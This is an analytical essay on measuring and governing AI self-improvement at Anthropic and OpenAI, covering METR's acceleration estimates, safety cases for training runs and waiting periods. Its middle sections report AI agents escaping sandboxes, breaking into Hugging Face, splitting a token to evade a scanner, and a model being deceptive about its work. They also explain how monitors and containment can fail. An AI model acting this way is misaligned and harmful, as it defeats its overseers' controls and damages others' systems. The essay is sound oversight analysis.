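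The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, which implies that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at its old pace, in one year.

The 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 describes uncertainty in that comparison. METR's overall judgement was less precise. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The evaluators disagreed, though most of those on the project accepted the estimate of about two. They also had prior reasons to doubt any large acceleration, because research tends to get harder and progress depends on growing amounts of computing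 power.

METR listed reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

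Whether progress appears to have accelerated also depends on which models and tests are considered. According to thezvi, someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had not accelerated, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. METR also had data on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, which The Indian Express lists as Models 2, 3 and 4. Earlier in the year, Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, used a different measure, METR's estimate of how long a task a model can complete. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the existing trend at a 50 percent success rate and roughly on it at 80 percent.

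METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. The finding matters because a one-off doubling is much less dangerous than a doubling that leads to another.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

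Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling in the pace of progress that is attributable to AI, so a faster pace alone does not meet it. Attributing progress to AI requires an estimate of how much progress the company would have made without it, and measuring actual progress cannot provide that estimate.

Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20, and its computing power has also grown quickly. The table shows three assumptions about how much the models would have gained this year without help from AI.

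| Assumption | Points without AI | Points due to AI | Share of the increase due to AI | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress would have continued at the old pace | 10 | 10 | 100% | 2.0 times |
| Extra computing power would have increased the pace | 14 | 6 | 60% | 1.4 times |
| Research would have become harder and slowed down | 8 | 12 | 120% | 2.5 times |

The measured pace doubled in every row, but AI accounted for the full doubling only in the first and third. AI's share in the third row is above 100 percent because AI also offset a slowdown.

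METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but described this figure as very uncertain, Infobae reports. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and the 20 percent not due to AI is 0.18. Without AI the pace would have been 1.18, so AI multiplied it by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. The same calculation with the top of METR's interval gives 2.8/1.36, or about 2.1. On these assumptions, AI has doubled Anthropic's pace of progress only if the true figure is near the top of the range. Cotra may have reached a different conclusion by reading the definition differently. If the definition requires only that progress has doubled and that AI is the main cause, METR's central estimate nearly meets it.

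Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI's help with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have developed that method without AI's help, and scores would still have risen faster. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025.

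One way to estimate AI's share is to add up how much it helps individual researchers, but that evidence is poor. In informal Slack polls, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

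Even much lower claims have drawn doubt. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one interpretation of a fourfold gain, which is that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI assistance if its technical employees could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. It describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

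Counts of code have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) examined in July what the figure would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. One of its models is the Cobb–Douglas formula from economics, which in this case can be written as

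output = C^β × N^(1−β)

where C is the amount of coding done, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and only C rises, an eightfold increase in code raises a researcher's output by √8, or about 2.8 times. METR found that all its models implied a gain of more than two, even with no help on other work.

But progress also depends on the computing power available for experiments. If researchers' output and computing power mattered equally, and computing power stayed the same, 2.8 times the output would multiply the pace of progress by √2.8, or about 1.7. An eightfold increase in code could therefore still leave a company short of doubling its pace of progress. These weights are assumptions, and giving more weight to coding or to researchers would raise the estimate.

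A randomised trial would avoid some of this guesswork, but METR has found that trials are getting harder to run. In a February update on its trial of software developers, METR (2026) reported that its data often left out the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably also left out the most active AI users. The measured gain was therefore probably a lower bound. As developers rely more on AI, fewer may accept an experiment that forbids them to use it.

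### The critics' objections

Hyperdimensional reports two criticisms of METR's study from researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity. One is that the public version lacks rigour because Anthropic removed so much of it. The other is that Anthropic's progress seems to come from spending on computing power, which has grown even faster than the models' capabilities.

The objection about redactions is strong, and METR largely concedes it. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on missing material, but it acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. METR takes no payment for its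 evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. If he is right, publishing the evidence could increase the danger it is meant to measure. Thezvi suggests that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. This is possible, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

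METR partly answers the objection about computing power. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If a company triples its training compute every year and this adds 10 points to its score each year, continuing to triple it explains a gain of 10 points a year, but a gain of 20 would require faster growth in compute or some other cause.

Hyperdimensional replies that training is only one use of computing power. Anthropic also uses it to run the models that write software, design experiments and produce training data, and AI companies have increased this use enormously since METR's baseline period. This doesn't undermine METR's attribution if the comparison is with how fast Anthropic would progress without AI assistance, because the models' work then counts as AI's contribution, whatever it costs. But if the comparison is with how fast Anthropic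 would progress with the same models and its 2025 budget for running them, much of the gain could be due to spending. The second comparison is more useful for predicting whether the acceleration can continue, because a company can't increase its budget indefinitely.

The newsletter also questions what a doubling means. It distinguishes "weak recursion", in which a technology helps people improve it, from "strong recursion", in which it plans and develops its successor by itself. The author sees ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and almost none of strong recursion, and argues that people should keep control of AI development but not ban the use of AI in it. METR's findings fit this view. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although staff described signs that this might come soon.

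Anthropic's threshold measures the speed of progress, so weak recursion alone could meet it. Faster progress leaves less time to test each model and prepare for its effects, even when people direct every project, so counting weak recursion is a defect only if the sole danger is that people lose control of the research.

### Indicators that companies measure themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published indicators of how much research their models do. In September, Anthropic reported, based on its R&D Automation Index, that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. Thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of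 that year.

The index measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. Suppose a project consists of 100 days of tasks that people must do one after another, and AI makes 26 of those days unnecessary. The project then takes 74 days, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The true speed-up could be larger, since AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if Claude mostly leads easy tasks or tasks that staff would otherwise have skipped. An increase from 1 to 26 percent is a large change in how Anthropic works, but we can't tell from it whether the company has met the doubling criterion.

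OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

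The intern claim resembles OpenAI's High threshold, since both compare a model with a human employee. But the threshold is about the effect of giving every researcher such help, while the claim is about which tasks a system can finish. In both cases OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the measurement and announced the result. The claim may still be true, but a company may want to look advanced to investors and safe to regulators, and the same measurement can affect both impressions.

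### A reason to act, and its cost

A capability trigger gives a company a reason to act at a particular time, which a readiness control cannot do by itself. A fixed waiting period, such as Anthropic's 14 days, has the same length whether a model speeds up research by 5 percent or by 500 percent. The company can learn that 14 days has become too short from a finding that progress has doubled, but not from the rule itself. Defining the threshold in advance also gave Anthropic something specific to disclose to investors as the company approached it.

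The drawback is that assessing whether a threshold has been crossed takes time. On 5 November, METR published its view that the models of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier, had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. By then Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4. Requiring the acceleration to be sustained adds to the delay. If a company's pace doubled on 1 January, and it needed six months to show that the change had lasted and three more to analyse the data, it would confirm the doubling at the end of September. In those nine months it would have made as much progress as in 18 months at the old pace.

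The evidence on whether a trigger has been met can also be too sensitive to publish, as the redactions show. A company may have to reveal how it does its research to prove how much AI speeds up that research. By contrast, it can publish the start and end dates of a waiting period without helping its competitors build better models.

A lower threshold would reduce the delay and some of the disputes. METR's whole interval lies above 1.4, so a trigger at that level would have reduced disagreement about the pace, but not about how much of it was due to AI. A lower threshold would also require companies to act on smaller accelerations, some of which would prove harmless or temporary.

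## OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

Capability triggers let development continue by default. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should instead have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Recent models attempt many of these tasks as agents that run code and use tools, sometimes for hours, so a model can do damage during training, before anyone decides to release it.

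### The incidents behind the proposal

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs continued. OpenAI cited the July incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework.

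In September, a research model exploited a configuration error during training and reached the internet, where it queried a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Detecting the escape did not require measuring the model's capabilities, whereas the August pause rested partly on a capability assessment.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the paused models. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The interview is quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hopes to do more RL on the same base model, so the decision blocked one release but left open the route to later models.

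OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, and announced this on 23 October. Before resuming, it had teams of agents attack its research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents used previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred internet access during frontier training.

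The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Neither newspaper mentions a completed safety case among the conditions for resuming. OpenAI had published its guidelines only three days before training restarted.

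### What each part has to show

The technical guidelines have three parts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the evidence for each, and thezvi lists further items.

| Part | What the developer has to argue | Evidence that OpenAI names |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Training does not reward unwanted behaviour, and the model behaves as intended | Reviews of tasks and graders, analysis of earlier runs, alignment tests |
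| Containment | The model could not get out even if it tried | Attacks on the sandbox, the surrounding network and every service the model can touch |
| Monitoring | Someone would notice misbehaviour and stop it in time | Live monitoring that misses very little, alerts to a person on call, automatic pauses |

The alignment part is mainly about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing what its designers wanted. If the grader rewards this, training teaches the model to do it more often. OpenAI recommends that agents and people check the training data, and that developers adjust graders to penalise such exploits. It also wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to block progress if that rate crosses a threshold, because a model might behave well only when it expects a test.

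Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes out before acting. If a grader penalized suspicious reasoning, the model could learn to stop writing it out while still acting on it. Monitors can read the reasoning, but their findings should not be used to train the model.

To test containment, OpenAI recommends using checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during the training run, to attack the sandbox. The tests should include services that seem harmless, such as a stored copy of web pages, because an agent might use one to escape.

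OpenAI had already set some monitoring rules in August. Help Net Security reports that classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the system adds 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

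OpenAI has offered two pieces of evidence that its new monitoring system works. When it replayed records of the July Hugging Face incident through the system, the replay showed that an alert would have gone out about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In the September incident, the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The September result is better evidence because OpenAI already knew what the July agents had done when it built the system. But the September model had already reached the internet when the alert came, so monitoring limited the incident but didn't prevent it.

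### Who decides, and whether the rule binds

OpenAI's guidelines also say that the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist should approve a run. As part of the approval, staff should write down dissenting views and hold a "pre-mortem", in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and work out why. The developer should list the remaining risks, be able to pause the run or go back to an earlier version, and keep records that agents can't alter. After an incident, it should look for the root cause and publish what it found.

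All three approvers are OpenAI managers. Thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that a decision doesn't rest with one level of management. He would also count a model's attempt to break a rule as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This seems sensible because a blocked attempt is evidence about what the model will try when the safeguard is missing.

In September, these were recommendations. OpenAI wrote that documentation "should be required", called safety cases an "aspirational north star", and said it was still working on a framework. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and said a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the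 OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The requirement is therefore a company rule that OpenAI can change, and it binds OpenAI's staff but no other developer.

It also leaves other routes open. The September guidelines cover RL but not the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, or the use of a finished model inside the company. Internal use matters most for self-improvement because that is when a model can help research its successor. A safety case for a training run could therefore be sound without showing whether the resulting model should work on the next one. OpenAI had introduced a separate alignment test that Astra had to pass before wider internal use.

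### How capability returns through the containment argument

The gate looks like a readiness control because its opening condition concerns safeguards, and part of it is one. Without knowing what the model can do, an inspector can check whether three named people signed a document, whether records are tamper-proof and whether someone is on call.

Capability first matters in the coverage rule, because someone has to decide which runs are "frontier" runs. For example, OpenAI's August monitoring rules applied to training and evaluations involving tools for models of "Sol capability or higher" (Sol is an earlier OpenAI model).

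Containment also depends on a model's capability. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company asked a model built to work alone for long periods to find a faster way to train a small language model. The company told the model to post its results only to Slack. The task came from a benchmark whose instructions said to post them to GitHub, a public site, but the sandbox was supposed to block that. Earlier models had stopped at this point. The new one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted its results to GitHub.

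A safety case for the earlier models could have claimed that nothing in this sandbox would reach a public website, and every previous run would have supported it. The claim became false because the newer model was more persistent, even if nobody had changed the sandbox.

Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose the sandbox blocks a model on 1,000 tasks during a training run. Each attempt to get past it has a small, independent chance p of succeeding. After n attempts, the chance of at least one escape is

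1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Model | Attempts per task | Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5% |
| Keeps trying | 200 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 18% |
| Keeps trying and is more skilled | 200 | 1 in 100,000 | 86% |

A developer that accepted a risk of 1 percent could train only the model in the top row. An inspector who examined only the sandbox could not tell which row applied, because the sandbox is the same in every row. Someone has to estimate how persistently and how skilfully the model will try. The formula probably understates the risk from the stronger models, since a real agent learns from its failed attempts.

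OpenAI tests the sandbox by having its strongest models attack it. This measures the relevant skill directly, without needing a score for general capability, but it is still a capability assessment. OpenAI acknowledges this when it describes judging whether its protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". The result also goes out of date as training continues, because a checkpoint from the middle of a run may be weaker than the final model. A model that recognises the exercise as a test might not try its hardest. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that it was getting harder to determine how capable a model is (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*).

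A developer could try to build containment that works however capable the model is. For example, no model can escape over a network from a computer that has no physical connection to any other. OpenAI's ban on live internet access is a step in this direction. But a large training run needs many connected machines, and the ban depends on software and settings that may contain flaws of the kind OpenAI's agents found. The finished model also leaves the sandbox when the company starts using it.

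### The developer writes its own safety case

A company that wants a training run to continue also writes the argument that continuing is safe. This is practical because the developer knows the most about the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also gives developers this responsibility, proposing safety cases as one way for them to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. The arrangement is reasonable only if someone with less to gain can check the argument.

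Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that people who see the risks first must be able to disagree openly and work closely with outside experts. They said the firings had made former colleagues afraid to do either.

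OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* also quotes OpenAI's promise to embed external assessors. Whichever account of the dismissals is right, internal critics can't replace outside reviewers, because they work for the company whose safety case they are criticising.

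On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It described their work as complementing its safety cases. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out Apollo's part, in which a team of six will spend four months testing four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards.
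- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These are close to the claims that the alignment and monitoring parts of a safety case must establish, so Apollo's work could test OpenAI's argument directly. Apollo can publish its conclusions, including unfavourable ones. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. It can't publish findings based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently.

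Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The terms he quotes give Apollo a right to publish, which is an improvement on a document that only its writers have seen, but OpenAI still decides whether to proceed with a run.

### Confidence is hard to quantify

A safety case has to show that a system is "acceptably safe" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). For a training run, that means stating how much risk is acceptable and showing that the actual risk is lower.

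Testing alone can rarely do this. If n independent attempts to escape all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. In the example above, the more persistent models make 200,000 attempts in a run. To show that their chance of escaping is below 1 percent, testers would need about 60 million failed attempts, all by a model at least as skilled as the one in training.

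OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and called for laboratories to adopt the redundant protections of nuclear plants and busy airports. He thinks that controlling autonomous agents will need a new science, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

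OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. This is the best available reply, but how much the layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a sandbox has a 10 percent chance of failing during a run, and monitors have a 10 percent chance of missing an escape. If these failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 1 percent. If the skill that lets a model escape also lets it hide, the chance could be as high as 10 percent.

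In tests before training resumed, the attacking agents found no easy way to get online that would also have hidden them from the monitors, according to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune. This is useful evidence against a joint failure, but it doesn't rule out a route that would take some effort.

People also disagree about how much risk to accept. The security researcher Sean Heelan complained that OpenAI treats RL as something that must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks RL should happen only if the company can guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. Thezvi would accept some expected interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did so, but not if the damage might be catastrophic. Heelan's standard is simpler, but testing could never prove that a training run meets it. Thezvi's requires an upper limit on the damage, which depends on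 what the model can do outside its training environment.

A list of risks may also omit the one that matters. Pre-mortems and written dissents should help, since staff use them to look for gaps. In its post on long-running models, OpenAI says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and recommends limited, monitored use to find what the tests missed. This works when early failures are small enough to learn from.

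### Monitoring evidence can weaken

A monitor that catches misbehavior in one generation of models may miss it in the next. The long-running model in OpenAI's July post tried to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation service. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. Each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session.

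In that case the model openly wrote that it was getting round the scanner, which made it easier to catch. Developers can't count on this continuing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said that monitoring the chain of thought may become less effective as advanced models do more computation without writing it out, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. There are signs that this has begun. Korbak and colleagues mention that Korbak had investigated why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor.

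OpenAI's response is to measure this property, which it calls monitorability, during training and to use monitors that don't rely on written reasoning, such as the classifiers that read internal activity. Measuring monitorability would at least show when old evidence no longer applies. A safety case that relies on last year's detection rates for this year's model is flawed in the same way as one that relies on a sandbox test in which the model gave up.

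### Altman and Brockman's proposed limits

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published an essay, "People must remain in control of the future". The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) sets out its two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, though these limits can change as confidence in safety techniques grows. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

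The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on monitorability. Altman and Brockman want the standards to be shared, so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They cite the September pause, saying that OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

This proposal measures capability openly, where the guidelines for training runs bring it in through the argument about containment. The main yardstick would be perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at each of N places in a text, its perplexity is

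exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/16 has a perplexity of 16, as if it were choosing at random among 16 options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki acknowledges such figures are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of 1/16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although the two predictions are equally good. Laboratories could correct for this by measuring perplexity per word or per character on the same text, but they would have to agree on the text and keep it out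 of their training data.

OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time, but the figures come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Developers often produce those gains through RL, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while RL made its models much more capable. The other evaluations would have to detect this. InfoCom notes that the essay leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might have.

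## Anthropic's waiting period before a new model helps build the next

On 30 November 2026, the day Altman and Brockman proposed their limits, Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which announced a waiting period at Anthropic. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The restriction ends after 14 days, whatever the model scores on any test. Safety and security work is exempt, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

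Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says that Anthropic may lengthen it. In a passage that Häggström quotes, he treats RSI as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used models for years to make chip calculations more efficient and to write code that filters data. At the other end is "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without anyone intervening or understanding the process. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to do this, and he presents a waiting period as a principled way to draw a line between the two ends. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. The wait keeps the loop from running out of control and gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

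### The proposed law

In September, Amodei suggested a "speed limit" on self-improvement as a possible part of global talks (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). By November he wanted Congress to impose one. A company would have to wait before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could increase it substantially.

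The speed limit is one of five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises them:

- Risk assessment: companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Testing and auditing: a government agency or licensed third parties test models and can block both releases and internal training.
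- Embedded evaluators: outsiders work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
- A speed limit on RSI: a new model waits before it helps improve the next one.
- Pacing the frontier: capability thresholds block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not kept up.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants the law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also says that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness.

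Of the five, only the speed limit can be satisfied just by waiting. If staff discover on day 10 that a new model hides its mistakes, Anthropic's wait still ends after day 14, and something else has to keep the model out of research. The testers' power to block internal training under the proposed law might do this, but under Anthropic's present rule the company decides.

### The delay to pretraining

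Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei says the delay of at least six weeks is meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident caused it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, so the start of pretraining depends on the company's own judgment of its preparation.

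Anthropic used some of the time to move technical employees from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens had already moved and more than 100 others were moving when the essay appeared, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious.

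Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by a software developer, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see when it actually starts. It also points out that Anthropic had already told investors, in its S-1 of 26 October, that it was delaying a new base model "for more than a month". The developer does believe the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

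The postponement left other routes open. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, two weeks after it disclosed the delay. It has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and The Straits Times reports that the company also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Delaying internal use matters more for self-improvement than delaying a release, because a developer may still be using an unreleased model to build the next one.

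### Where somebody has to judge capability

It is easy to check whether 14 days have passed, but harder to decide whether the rule applies, because it is unclear whose frontier "advances the frontier" refers to. If a rival releases a stronger model a week earlier, a new Claude model could be Anthropic's best without being the best in the world. It could also set a record in chemistry and fall short in coding. A small, cheap model might not advance any frontier but still speed up research, because the company can afford to run thousands of copies.

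The proposed law's wording, "significantly greater capabilities", also raises the question of how large the gap must be. Suppose the agency treats a gain of 10 points on some index as significant, and compares each model with the one before it. A company that trained four models in a row, each 6 points better than the last, would gain 24 points without having to wait. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, but it would still need the index.

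People can also disagree about whether a project is exempt safety work or capability research. For example, a grader that catches cheating in reinforcement learning makes a model more honest, but it also makes training on difficult tasks more effective. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's essay says that an evaluator could judge such cases. The same problem affects a policy discussed in AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier*, a legal limit on how much risk a company may create. To enforce that limit, auditors would have to work out which interactions involved a model helping to automate AI research.

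An agency would need a reason to extend the wait. The extension would depend on a capability assessment if the reason were that a model seemed unusually capable, but not if the reason were that the required tests had not finished.

The waiting period's starting date also needs a definition, although this doesn't require judging capability. A developer can save a usable checkpoint weeks before training ends, and can resume training a model that seemed finished. If the waiting period starts only when training ends and the ban covers only finished models, staff could use a nearly finished model for research before the wait begins.

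### How many cycles fit into a year

Suppose a new model needs T days to help produce its successor, and has to wait W days before it starts. If nothing else changes, the number of cycles in a year is

365 / (T + W)

| Working time per cycle | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
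| Close to zero | No limit | 26.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

A 14-day wait reduces the number of cycles by 7 percent when each takes 180 days, 19 percent when each takes 60, and 58 percent when each takes 10. However fast the work gets, the number of cycles a year can't exceed 365 divided by the wait in days. The rule therefore slows a company only slightly while its cycles last for months, but much more if automation shortens them to days, even if nobody notices or measures the change. This is the best argument for a fixed wait, and the reason the comparison with a control rod is apt.

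The table's figures are calculated as if work on the next model stops during the wait, but people and older models can continue it. Suppose older models do this research 80 percent as fast as the newest one would. In a 14-day wait, they complete 11.2 days' worth of the newest model's work. The wait then lengthens a 60-day cycle to 62.8 days instead of 74, so the company completes 5.8 cycles a year instead of 4.9.

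With 10-day cycles, the older models would finish the successor in 12.5 days, before the newest model's wait was over. The company could then train 29 models a year, more than the supposed maximum of 26. The maximum still applies to a chain in which each model helps build the next. Each link takes at least 14 days because no model can contribute until its own wait has ended. How much this route substitution weakens the rule depends on how good the older models are.

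### What a delay does to exponential growth

A simple equation describes a company that never stops work but always relies on somewhat outdated models:

x′(t) = a · x(t − τ)

Here x is capability, x′ is how fast it grows, and a is the strength of the feedback. The delay τ is the time between an improvement in capability and its effect on research. Without a delay, capability grows exponentially at rate a. A delay makes today's research depend on capability τ days ago.

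To find the new growth rate, assume that x grows like e^(λt) and substitute this into the equation, which gives

λ = a · e^(−λτ)

As λ increases from zero, the left side rises from zero and the right side falls from a, so they meet at one positive value of λ, however long the delay is. A longer delay lowers that value but never brings it to zero, so growth slows but remains exponential.

The table shows how long capability takes to double if τ is the working time plus the wait. The values of a are invented.

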